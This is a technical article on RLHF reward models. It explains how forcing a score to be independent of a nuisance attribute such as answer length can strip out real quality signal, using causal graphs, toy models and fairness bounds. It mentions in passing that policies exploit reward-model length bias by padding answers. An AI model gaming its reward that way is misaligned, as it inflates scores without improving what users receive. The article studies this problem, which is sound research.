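# When Making a Reward Model Independent of a Nuisance Attribute Removes Real Quality Signal

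## Reward models, nuisance attributes and the demand for independence

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement because nobody can write a formula for how helpful a reply is. The overall technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

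Reward models learn unwanted biases from their training data. The best known is a tendency to score longer answers higher, regardless of what the extra words contain. A common remedy is to require the score to be statistically independent of length or any other nuisance attribute, meaning a measurable property that the designer wants the score to ignore. If the attribute is related to the answer's actual quality, this requirement also removes some of the score's information about quality.

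### From answer pairs to a score

Raters see a prompt $x$ with two answers and pick one. To turn these choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength, and the probability that an item wins is its share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is the exponential of a score $r$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

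$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training then looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

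averaged over all pairs. It is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, 0.69 at a tie and 2.13 when the chosen answer trails by 2, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly do most of the work. The scorer itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number.

This loss depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so preference data determine the reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from this fact. The loss also doesn't account for why a rater chose an answer, so the model can lower it by using any attribute that helps predict the choice, whether accuracy or word count.

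### From a score to a policy

The language model that developers train against the score is the policy, written $\pi$. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, typically the same model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two answers and one scores half a point higher, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 148 times as often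 as the other.

Best-of-N selection is simpler and leaves the language model unchanged. It samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.2 for eight samples. In their toy case, the model has two equally likely outputs, and best-of-N returns the lower-scoring one with probability $1/2^N$, or 1 in 256 for eight samples.

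Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size. With either method, a small but systematic score advantage can greatly change what users read.

### Length as the standard example

Raters often struggle to judge complex answers, and, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they may take length as a sign of thoroughness even when a shorter answer would be better. The bias toward longer answers in preference data can be mild. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (long answers to questions, labelled by humans), 59.6% in a dataset of technical questions labelled by upvotes, and 63.1% in a dataset of synthetic dialogues.

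The trained reward models favored longer answers much more strongly. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 for reward models trained on the three sets. Reinforcement learning against the WebGPT model lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens (words or word fragments) to 230. To measure how much of the gain in score came from something other than length, the team compared answers of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning. The share was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on the dialogues and 53% on the technical questions.

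Those were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and some newer models behave differently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model pad correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the padded versions. Several of the newest ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalized the padded versions so heavily that they sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. This is overcorrection, meaning debiasing that lowers true quality, in this case by reversing the bias.

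### A longer answer that deserves its higher score

Suppose someone asks how to replace a light switch. One answer has 24 words: "Unscrew the old switch, move its wires to the same terminals on the new one, and screw the new switch to the wall box." A second answer adds a sentence before this: "Turn off the circuit at the breaker and check with a tester that the wires are dead." It has 41 words and is better, because the added step may prevent an electric shock. A third answer opens instead with "Great question! Replacing a light switch is a satisfying job that many people can do at home." It also has 41 words, but it is no better than the first.

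Whether a rater prefers the second answer or the third to the first, the chosen answer is 17 words longer. Only the preference for the second answer gives the reward model information about quality. The association between length and score therefore has a quality signal, which reflects how good the answers are, and a spurious part, which comes from raters' habits or from how the data were assembled.

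Some experimental evidence supports taking the quality signal in length seriously. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the judged quality of an answer into desirability (correctness, consistency, absence of toxicity), which does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does. With GPT-4 as judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when the researchers repeated the same answer three times, adding no information, the longer version lost to the original more often than not. This judge evidently did not reward length alone. The experiment does not show whether the extra information in detailed answers was useful to anyone, because the win rate measures GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 may share the raters' habits.

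### Arrows, mediators and common causes

Causal graphs give a compact way to say where an association comes from. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Length can be linked to the rater's choice in several ways:

- Length → choice. The rater picks the longer answer because it is longer. This is a direct effect.
- Length → information → choice. More room lets the writer include more, and the rater values what is included. This is an indirect effect, and information, which stands in between, is the mediator.
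- Length ← expertise → choice. Experts may write more and also make fewer mistakes. Expertise is then a common cause, and length and preference go together even if neither affects the other.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a parallel case in which a model must predict how many "helpful" votes a product review receives from its text, while ignoring sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful, so part of the link between sentiment and votes runs through a mediator. Product type is also a common cause of both if book reviews are more positive and book buyers are readier to click "helpful".

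Researchers disagree about which graph describes length. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a confounding factor that hides what people actually want, whereas for Hu and colleagues it has its effect mainly through information. One could also reverse the first arrow of the mediated path, since in the light-switch example the decision to include the safety step made the answer longer. The choice of graph determines what a designer should mean by a score that "does not depend on length".

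### Three meanings of "does not depend on"

$Z$ denotes the nuisance attribute, $Y$ the quality level or label of an answer, $T$ the prompt and answer together, and $r(T)$ the score.

**Marginal independence**, $r(T) \perp Z$, requires the score to have the same distribution at every value of the attribute over the whole dataset. If the attribute is length, long answers as a group must have the same score distribution as short ones.

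**Conditional independence**, $r(T) \perp Z \mid Y$, requires the reward to be independent of the nuisance attribute only among answers of the same quality. If the attribute is length, for example, long answers must have the same distribution of scores as short answers of the same quality.

**Counterfactual invariance** applies to individual answers. Let $T(z)$ be the prompt and answer as they would have been if the attribute had taken the value $z$, with everything else unchanged. The score $r$ is invariant if $r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$.

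A small example shows how they differ. Suppose there are 100 long answers, of which 80 are good, and 100 short answers, of which 40 are good. Suppose also, for now, that any answer can be lengthened or shortened without changing its quality. Rule A gives every good answer a score of 1 and every bad one a 0. Rule B gives a 1 to 60 answers in each group, choosing good ones first. Rule C attaches a fair coin toss to each answer and gives the answer a 1 if the toss is heads and the answer is long, or if the toss is tails and the answer is short.

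| Rule | Share of long answers scored 1 | Share of short answers scored 1 | Marginal independence | Conditional independence | Counterfactual invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quality | 80% | 40% | no | yes | yes |
| B: equal quota | 60% | 60% | yes | no | no |
| C: coin toss | about 50% | about 50% | yes | yes | no |

Rule A makes no mistakes, but it fails marginal independence because more of the long answers than the short ones are good. Rule B passes by marking down 20 good long answers and marking up 20 bad short ones. Rule C, adapted from a construction in Fawkes and Evans (2023), *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, satisfies both independence conditions, yet changing the length of any answer would flip its score. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independence conditions limits how often the output would change if the attribute did.

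Rule A's invariance depends on the assumption that length can change while quality stays the same. If a shorter version of the light-switch answer would have dropped the sentence about the breaker, rule A is no longer counterfactually invariant, nor should it be. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define an invariant reward model as one that relies only on the part of the prompt and answer that the attribute does not causally influence. Under that definition, the model has to ignore the safety step whenever length determines whether the step is included.

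### The penalized objective

Counterfactual invariance is hard to train for directly, because a dataset contains each answer at one length only. Wang and colleagues remark on how difficult it is to produce the 50-word counterpart of a given 100-word response. Researchers therefore fall back on an independence condition that an invariant score would have to meet. Veitch and colleagues show that the causal graph decides which condition this is, and that the marginal and conditional versions are generally incompatible. The usual training objective has the form

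$$\min_r \; L_{\text{pref}}(r) \;+\; \lambda\, D(r, Z).$$

Here $D$ is an independence penalty, which measures the dependence between the score and the attribute and is zero when they are independent. Wang and colleagues, for instance, sort answers into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins' score distributions. For the conditional version, they do this separately for chosen and rejected answers. This holds quality fixed only roughly because, as Lambert points out, a chosen answer is often incorrect and merely better than the rejected one.

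The weight $\lambda$ controls how much fit to the raters' choices the designer will give up to reduce dependence. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is the ordinary preference loss, and as $\lambda$ grows the penalty approaches a strict constraint. However, $\lambda$ cannot control which part of the dependence is removed, because neither the preference loss nor the penalty distinguishes the quality signal from the spurious part. The preference loss favours everything that predicts the raters' choices, including habits, and a marginal penalty applies to everything that varies with length, including the safety step.

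The marginal version can also penalize two reward models differently even when they agree on every comparison between answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score on prompts that call for long answers does not change the preference loss, but it changes the relationship between score and length across the dataset, which can change the penalty.

Fein and colleagues want no difference in reward due to length among equally correct answers, a narrower target than overall neutrality to length. This is easy to state for school maths, where anyone can check the result, but most prompts have no such check. Lamparth and colleagues propose a statistical criterion under which an attribute is spurious if, given the prompt and the other measured features of the answer, the expected true reward does not vary with it. By this standard, whether length is spurious depends on what else the designer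 has measured. Length may well be superfluous if "mentions the safety step" is among the features. If that feature is missing, length carries some of its information, and a penalty on length removes that information.

The question is when removing a score's dependence on an attribute makes the score worse, meaning that it selects worse answers, or trains a policy to give worse answers, than it would have with the bias left in.

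## How much quality signal an independence constraint removes

Whether a score gets worse when it is made independent of length depends on how closely length tracks quality and how much extra credit raters give for length. A model with two random variables shows exactly how these trade off. The model leaves out rater noise, differences between prompts and much else, so its percentages only illustrate the mechanism and can't be used to predict what would happen to a real reward model.

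### A model with two variables

Let $L$ be the length of an answer and $U$ all of its merit that has nothing to do with length. Both are standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and they are independent of each other. Quality is a mixture of the two:

$$Q = gL + \sqrt{1-g^2}\,U, \qquad 0 < g < 1.$$

The factor in front of $U$ keeps the variance of $Q$ at 1, which makes $g$ the correlation between length and quality. Raters give length more credit than it deserves, so their judgements follow

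$$S = Q + dL = (g+d)L + \sqrt{1-g^2}\,U, \qquad d > 0.$$

Here $gL$ is the quality signal in length and $dL$ is the spurious part. An ordinary reward model with enough data learns $S$. Its covariance with quality is $g(g+d) + (1-g^2) = 1 + gd$, and its variance is $(g+d)^2 + 1 - g^2 = 1 + 2gd + d^2$, so

$$\operatorname{corr}(S,Q) = \frac{1+gd}{\sqrt{1+2gd+d^2}}.$$

Now suppose the designer requires a score $T$ that is independent of $L$. Scale $T$ to variance 1. Its covariance with $L$ is zero, so only $U$ can connect it to quality:

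$$\operatorname{corr}(T,Q) = \sqrt{1-g^2}\,\operatorname{Cov}(T,U) \le \sqrt{1-g^2}.$$

The score $T = U$ reaches this limit, so it is the best the constraint allows. The limit doesn't depend on $d$, and the constraint removes everything length contributes, whether the raters' bias was large or small.

Independence is an improvement when $\sqrt{1-g^2}$ is larger than the correlation of the biased score. Squaring both sides and collecting terms turns this into

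$$(d+g)\big((1-2g^2)\,d - g\big) > 0.$$

The first factor is positive whenever $d$ is. If $g^2$ is below one half, independence therefore helps only when

$$d > \frac{g}{1-2g^2},$$

and if $g^2$ is one half or more, it doesn't help for any positive $d$.

For a weak correlation the threshold is close to $g$ itself. At $g = 0.1$ it is 0.102, so independence helps as soon as the spurious weight on length slightly exceeds the deserved weight. The threshold then rises quickly, to 0.37 at $g = 0.3$, 1 at $g = 0.5$ and 2.1 at $g = 0.6$. The cut-off is at $g^2 = 1/2$ because the biased score approaches a plain word count as $d$ grows, and the correlation between word count and quality is still $g$. Once $g^2$ reaches one half, ranking answers by length alone is at least as good as ranking them by everything except length.

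### What this does to rankings

If two jointly normal variables have correlation $\rho$, they rank a random pair of answers in the same order with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which converts each correlation into the share of pairs that a score ranks correctly. The last column below gives the average quality of the answer that best-of-8 selection picks, in standard deviations above the mean. It equals $1.42\rho$ because the highest of eight standard normal draws averages 1.42. All rows use $g = 0.5$.

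| Score | Correlation with quality | Pairs ranked correctly | Quality of best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, $d = 0.3$ | 0.975 | 92.9% | 1.39 |
| Biased, $d = 1.5$ | 0.803 | 79.7% | 1.14 |
| Independent of length | 0.866 | 83.3% | 1.23 |
| Biased, with only $dL$ subtracted | 1 | 100% | 1.42 |

With the milder bias, making the score independent of length more than doubles the share of misranked pairs, from 7.1% to 16.7%. With the stronger bias, independence improves accuracy, but it recovers less than a fifth of the lost accuracy. The same pattern holds in reinforcement learning because, in this model, a policy at a given KL divergence from the reference model gains $\rho\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ in average quality, where $\rho$ is the score's correlation with quality. A score that is less correlated with quality therefore trains a worse policy at the same KL divergence.

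Subtracting only $dL$ returns $Q$ exactly here, so a designer who knew $d$ would need no independence penalty. In practice, a designer can estimate the total weight on length from raters' choices, which is 0.8 in the mild case, but can't tell from them that 0.5 of it is deserved. A soft penalty that gradually shrinks the weight from 0.8 to 0 reaches the ideal value of 0.5 after removing three eighths of it, but nothing in the training objective indicates that it should stop there.

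The loss looks similar when one measures squared error instead of rankings. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, study models that predict how students will perform, and ask what it costs to remove the average difference between two groups from the predictions. They prove that the smallest possible increase in mean squared error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(f^*)\,\operatorname{corr}(f^*, q)^2,$$

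where $f^*$ is the best unconstrained prediction and $q$ is the probability that a student belongs to a given group, judged from the same information. This is a minimum over all methods, so better engineering cannot lower it. Applying the same argument to the two-variable model, with quality in place of $f^*$ and length in place of $q$, gives $g^2$. At $g = 0.5$, independence costs a quarter of the variance of quality. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) does similar accounting for linear regression: it regresses the predictors on the sensitive attribute, keeps only the residuals, and compares the share of variance explained before and after.

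Hounzinhin and colleagues also show that the added squared error is quadratic in the fraction of the gap removed, so removing half of the gap adds a quarter of the error that removing all of it would add. Partial removal does proportionally more damage to rankings. If a designer starts from a perfect score with $g = 0.5$ and removes half the weight on length, the squared error is a quarter of its value after full removal, but the score already misranks 7.7% of pairs, almost half of the 16.7% that it misranks after full removal.

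The independent score misses quality by $gL$, so it is always too low for long answers and too high for short ones. In the student models, equalizing the predictions makes the weaker group look more capable than it is, so a tutoring system that offers help when predicted success is low would offer that group less. The damage can look small on average. In one neural network that predicts students' next answers, the correction raised the Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities) by 0.021. But the errors within a group lean in the same direction on average, and selection by score acts on such systematic differences.

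### The loss follows the correlation, whatever causes it

The derivation does not depend on why length and quality are correlated. Length may raise quality by adding information, or expertise may cause both. If the correlation is 0.5 in both cases and the variables are jointly normal, length and quality have the same joint distribution, so every number in the table stays the same. If expertise is the common cause, $U$ is what remains of quality after subtracting the part that length predicts.

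The case for invariance usually rests on causal arguments. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, argue that invariance to a nuisance factor is a sensible goal only if the factor doesn't itself cause the label. The common-cause case meets this condition, but marginal independence still loses 16.7% of pairs on data like the training data. The causal structure still matters for other purposes, such as predicting what happens when a policy starts to change the length of its answers, and it determines which independence condition a designer should want.

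Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which a feature with no effect of its own on true reward still takes true reward with it. The true reward is $w$ times a quality feature. The learned reward adds $a$ times a length-like feature, which correlates with the quality feature at $\sigma$ under the reference model. Deleting the length-like term changes the true reward of the optimized policy by

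$$\Delta J = -\frac{\sigma a w}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL term. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $a = w = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, the average true reward falls from 0.375 to 0.25, even though the deleted term was entirely spurious.

The drop in this result comes from weaker optimization, because the comparison holds $\beta$ fixed. Removing a term makes the reward vary less, so the policy moves less far from the reference model, and here the KL divergence falls from 0.094 to 0.031. If the designer lowers $\beta$ until the policy moves as far as before, the corrected reward reaches 0.433 and beats the biased one. An independence constraint removes both the length-like term and the part of the quality feature that correlates with length. Losing that part lowers the score's correlation with true reward, and no choice of $\beta$ can restore it.

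### What survives: rankings among answers of equal length

Among answers of the same length, $gL$ is constant, so $U$ and $Q$ rank them in the same order and the independent score makes no mistakes. The biased score makes none either, because $dL$ is also constant. Both scores misrank only pairs of different length, and their error rates depend on the size of the difference. The table gives the share of misranked pairs when one answer is longer than the other by a fixed number of standard deviations, again with $g = 0.5$.

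| Difference in length | Independent of length | Biased, $d = 0.3$ | Biased, $d = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 15.8% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 11.1% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 39.0% | 8.5% | 11.0% |

The independent score becomes steadily less accurate as the difference in length grows, eventually approaching chance, because it can't use the fact that an answer three standard deviations longer is very probably better. The biased scores improve again at large differences because the longer answer is then usually better, even if the raters believed this for bad reasons. At a difference of two standard deviations, even the strongly biased score beats the independent one, but this advantage disappears across all pairs because most differ by less.

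The pattern doesn't depend on normal distributions. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derive the score that has the least squared error among all scores independent of a group attribute. For length, the groups would be bins. Write $F_k$ for the cumulative distribution of quality in bin $k$ and $p_k$ for the bin's share of all answers. An answer in bin $b$ with quality $q$ then receives

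$$T = \sum_k p_k\, F_k^{-1}\big(F_b(q)\big).$$

The inner function converts an answer's quality into a percentile within that answer's bin. The sum averages the quality at that percentile across all bins. Two answers at the same percentile of their bins therefore get the same score, however much they differ in quality.

In the model with $g = 0.5$, an answer one standard deviation shorter than average, at the 70th percentile of quality among answers of that length, has quality $-0.05$. An answer one standard deviation longer than average, at the 60th percentile for its length, has quality 0.72. The constrained score ranks the short answer higher because its percentile within its length group is higher.

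Chzhen and colleagues also give the minimum loss of accuracy from the constraint. It is the average squared Wasserstein distance between each group's distribution of quality and a common compromise distribution. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The loss is zero if the groups have identical distributions. In the two-variable model it is $g^2$, which matches the other calculation.

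The best constrained score is guaranteed to preserve order within groups only when it can use the attribute. A worse score can satisfy the same constraint while scrambling the order within every group, as the coin-toss rule does. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study a two-valued attribute that the predictor is not allowed to see. In that case, the best constrained predictor generally doesn't preserve order within a group. It relies on a guess about the attribute, so it can raise or lower an item's score for features that hint at the group but have no bearing on quality. Length doesn't cause this problem, since any reward model can determine it from the answer. If the text reveals the attribute only indirectly, such as who wrote it, the loss of quality signal can also affect comparisons within each group.

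### A bound for any distribution

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives a bound that holds for any data distribution. The bound applies to yes-or-no decisions, so suppose each answer is either good or bad and a system accepts answers whose score exceeds some threshold. If the score is independent of length, the system accepts the same share of long answers as of short ones, at any threshold.

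Suppose 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good, so the base rates are $p_1 = 0.7$ and $p_0 = 0.4$. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the shares of long and short answers that the system accepts, and let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be its error rates on them. The proof has three steps.

1. In each group, the share accepted can differ from the share of good answers only through mistakes, so $|p_1 - a_1| \le e_1$ and $|p_0 - a_0| \le e_0$.
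2. Independence makes the shares accepted equal: $a_1 = a_0 = a$.
3. By the triangle inequality, $|p_1 - p_0| \le |p_1 - a| + |a - p_0| \le e_1 + e_0$.

The two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates, here 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. No choice of model, features or training method avoids this. An equal quota of 55%, filled with good answers first as in rule B of the earlier example, reaches this minimum, with an error rate of 15% in each group. Any common rate between 40% and 70% gives the same total and changes only how the errors are split between the groups.

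The bound adds the two rates without weighting them by group size. If 80% of answers are long, a system that accepts 70% of each group can make no mistakes on long answers and be wrong about 30% of short ones, for an overall error of only 6%. An average over all answers would hide most of the error on short ones.

Penalties used in practice seldom achieve exact independence. Zhao and Gordon show that any remaining difference in acceptance rates is subtracted from the lower bound on error. In the example, a remaining difference of 10 points still leaves at least 20 points of error.

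They also trained a neural network to predict from US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, with a penalty for encoding gender. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a difference of 19.7 percentage points.

| Weight of penalty | Difference in acceptance rates | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
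| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

The error rises with the penalty, as expected from the theory, but the bound can be loose. At a penalty weight of 5, the lower bound on total error is 0.165, while the network trained without any penalty already had a total error of 0.275. The bound applies to total error, not to the error the constraint adds. Removing most of the difference in acceptance rates added 2 points of error. The last tenfold increase in the penalty added another 6.5 points but barely increased independence, so that further error probably comes more from training under a heavy penalty than from the base rates.

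The bound doesn't always apply to conditions weaker than full independence. Suppose that a score gives 1 to good answers and 0 to bad ones, and that the designer only wants long and short answers to have equal average scores. Subtracting 0.15 from every long answer's score and adding 0.15 to every short one's achieves this. Good answers now score 0.85 or 1.15 and bad ones −0.15 or 0.15, so the squared error rises but every good answer still outranks every bad one. Hounzinhin and colleagues stress that their result concerns equal averages, which don't imply equal distributions. The bound also doesn't apply to conditional independence, because a perfect score satisfies that condition whatever the base rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the corresponding point about accuracy parity, the requirement that error rates be equal across groups.

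### What the bound does not cover

The bound counts errors against a particular set of labels. If those labels are raters' verdicts, the difference in base rates includes the raters' bias, and part of the "error" that independence causes is disagreement with raters who were wrong. In the two-variable model with $g = 0.5$ and the strong bias $d = 1.5$, the independent score agrees with the raters on only 63.0% of pairs, while the biased score agrees with them on all pairs. But the independent score ranks quality correctly on 83.3% of pairs, compared with 79.7% for the biased score. With the mild bias, agreement with the raters falls to 76.3%, and accuracy on quality falls as well. A drop in preference accuracy on held-out pairs therefore doesn't show whether the correction improved or worsened accuracy on quality.

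Research on fairness has made the same observation. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) points out that adding a constraint to an optimization problem typically worsens the solution, but can improve accuracy on the true distribution if the training data or labels are skewed. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that ideal distributions always exist on which one classifier is both optimally fair and optimally accurate, even though the same classifier shows a trade-off on the biased data. The proof does not guarantee that the true distribution in a given application is one of these ideal distributions.

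*ABCFair* (2024) provides some direct evidence by comparing fairness methods trained on biased labels, using a school performance dataset that also has unbiased labels. Greater fairness came with lower accuracy on the biased labels but higher accuracy on the unbiased ones, where the methods with the best trade-off by the usual measure did worse. In the two-variable model, this happens when $d$ is above the threshold. Labels with little bias would give the opposite result, so we can't apply the finding to length in reward models without knowing how biased the raters are.

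The bound also doesn't cover data that differ from the data used to measure the base rates. Suppose that length and quality correlate at 0.5 in training, but the score is later applied to answers whose length is unrelated to their quality, for instance because a language model pads at random. Quality is then $U$ alone, and the independent score ranks every pair correctly. The score with the mild bias ranks 76.3% of pairs correctly, and the one with the strong bias 63.0%. Even the score with only $dL$ subtracted, which matched quality perfectly in training, falls to 83.3% because it still rewards length, which no longer predicts quality. The independence constraint therefore lowers accuracy on the old distribution but protects against this change.

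*Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) measures the accuracy gained and lost under a fairness constraint, though the constraint is conditional (equal error rates of each type across groups) rather than marginal independence. In a simulation in which one group was scarce in the training data, the constrained classifier was 3% more accurate than the ordinary one on unbiased test data and 1% less accurate on test data with the training bias. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the constraint also improved accuracy when the test set represented all groups equally, and the unconstrained classifier was only 0.8% more accurate on test data like the training data. These losses were small, but the two-variable model suggests that the loss from marginal independence grows with the attribute's correlation with quality, and marginal independence helps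 only if that correlation weakens after training.

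## Which causal structures make the constraint wrong

An independence constraint reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the correlation between length and quality, regardless of what causes the correlation. But whether a designer should want the constraint depends on that cause. A good score is independent of length if longer answers win only because raters like long answers, but not if they win because their writers had more to say.

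### Which parts of a text the attribute affects

Veitch and colleagues divide a text into three parts according to their causal relations with the nuisance attribute $Z$ and the label $Y$:

- $X_Z^{\perp}$, which the attribute does not affect, though it may influence the label.
- $X_Y^{\perp}$, which has no effect on the label, though the attribute may affect it.
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, which the attribute affects and which in turn influences the label.

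In the answer about the light switch, with length as the attribute, the safety step belongs to the first part if the writer would have mentioned the breaker at any length, and to the third if the writer included it only because there was room. A counterfactually invariant score can use only the first part.

The independence condition such a score must meet depends partly on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Readers vote a product review helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. The label causes the text when a viewer settles on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it.

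The condition also depends on why the attribute and the label are associated. Under confounding, a common cause influences both. Under selection, both affect whether an example enters the dataset. For example, a dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating become associated in the dataset.

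| How the data arose | Condition that an invariant score meets |
|---|---|
| Text causes label, with possible confounding but no selection | Marginal independence |
| Text causes label, with possible selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | Conditional independence given the label |
| Label causes text | Conditional independence given the label |

"Purely spurious" means that once we know the attribute and the part of the text it doesn't affect, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

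These results follow from the fact that two independent causes become dependent if we look only at cases with the same effect. For example, if a rater approves exactly the answers that are accurate or long, an approved short answer must be accurate. So when the text and the attribute both influence the label, holding the label fixed creates a dependence between them, and the marginal condition is the right one. When the label causes the text, the attribute and the part of the text that the attribute doesn't affect are dependent through the label, and holding the label fixed removes that dependence. Under selection, the dataset contains only cases with the same value of a common effect, and holding the label fixed removes the dependence this creates.

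Raters choose after reading, so preference data belong in the first row unless someone filtered the pairs based on both length and choice. But the derivation also assumes that the unaffected part of the text is statistically independent of the attribute. Veitch and colleagues call this assumption their main limitation. If a common cause links the two, their procedure discards more information than necessary.

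Invariance can also reduce accuracy even when every assumption holds, because an invariant predictor ignores $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ even if that part would help in every setting where the predictor might be used. In the extreme case where the label always equals the attribute, the only invariant predictor is a constant.

### Matched and mismatched penalties

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by training BERT, an early language model, to classify text with either a marginal or a conditional penalty at various strengths. In one experiment, the model predicted whether a clothing review had a high or low star rating, a case where the label causes the text. The researchers added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", choosing suffixes that correlated with the rating. They then swapped the suffixes in the test reviews. The swap changed as few as 1.4% of predictions with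 the conditional penalty, which matches this causal structure. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy.

A second experiment used sentiment as the attribute and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The marginal penalty made the model less sensitive to the swap when the task was to predict helpfulness votes (text causes label), but more sensitive when the task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag (label causes text).

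The matching penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and label changed. In the training data for the helpfulness task, the two agreed in 30% of cases. When they agreed in 80% of test cases, the ordinary model did worse than chance, while models with a strong matching penalty did much better. These models were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary model on data like the training data.

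In a third experiment, the model judged whether one sentence contradicts another. Annotators had written the sentences to fit a given label, and negation words such as "not" often accompanied contradictions. The conditional penalty clearly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model was least accurate, but the marginal penalty did not.

The wrong penalty can therefore be useless or even harmful. However, the researchers knew the causal structure unusually well, while developers of reward models have to guess it. In the helpfulness data, the researchers had even created the association themselves by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews.

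### Four graphs for length

"Conditional independence" is ambiguous for reward models because it can mean that the reward is independent of the nuisance attribute given the answer's quality, or given the rater's choice. A reward that measured quality perfectly would meet the first condition under any causal graph. But a designer who could measure quality would train on it directly, and the data contain raters' choices instead.

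The table lists four accounts of how length and quality are related. In each, raters may also favour length for its own sake.

| Account | Is a perfect score marginally independent of length? | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length sways only the rater | Yes | Nothing |
| Thoroughness makes an answer both longer and better | No | Thoroughness |
| Prompt difficulty or writer skill affects both length and quality | No | Difficulty or skill |
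| Length makes room for information, which improves the answer | No | Information |

#### Length sways only the rater

Length and quality are unrelated here, and both influence the choice. Requiring the reward to be marginally independent of length is correct and removes no quality signal, but requiring independence conditional on the choice is a mistake.

Suppose half of all answers are long, and half of the answers of each length are good. Raters approve 90% of the good long answers, 60% of the good short ones, 40% of the bad long ones and 10% of the bad short ones. Among approved answers, 86% of the short ones are good but only 69% of the long ones, because a short answer has to be better to win approval. Among rejected answers, 31% of the short ones are good and 14% of the long ones. A score that measures quality perfectly therefore fails the conditional test. A penalty that enforces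 the condition would raise the scores of long answers relative to short ones, restoring some of the raters' bias.

Wang and colleagues build their causal reward model on a graph much like this one, with a direct arrow from the attribute to the rater's label. They derive the marginal condition from it and acknowledge that independence is "merely a necessary condition" for invariance. They hope that requiring independence narrows the range of possible models enough to guide training toward an invariant one. In their graph, length also affects a part of the answer that influences the label, so length can carry quality signal that the training target excludes.

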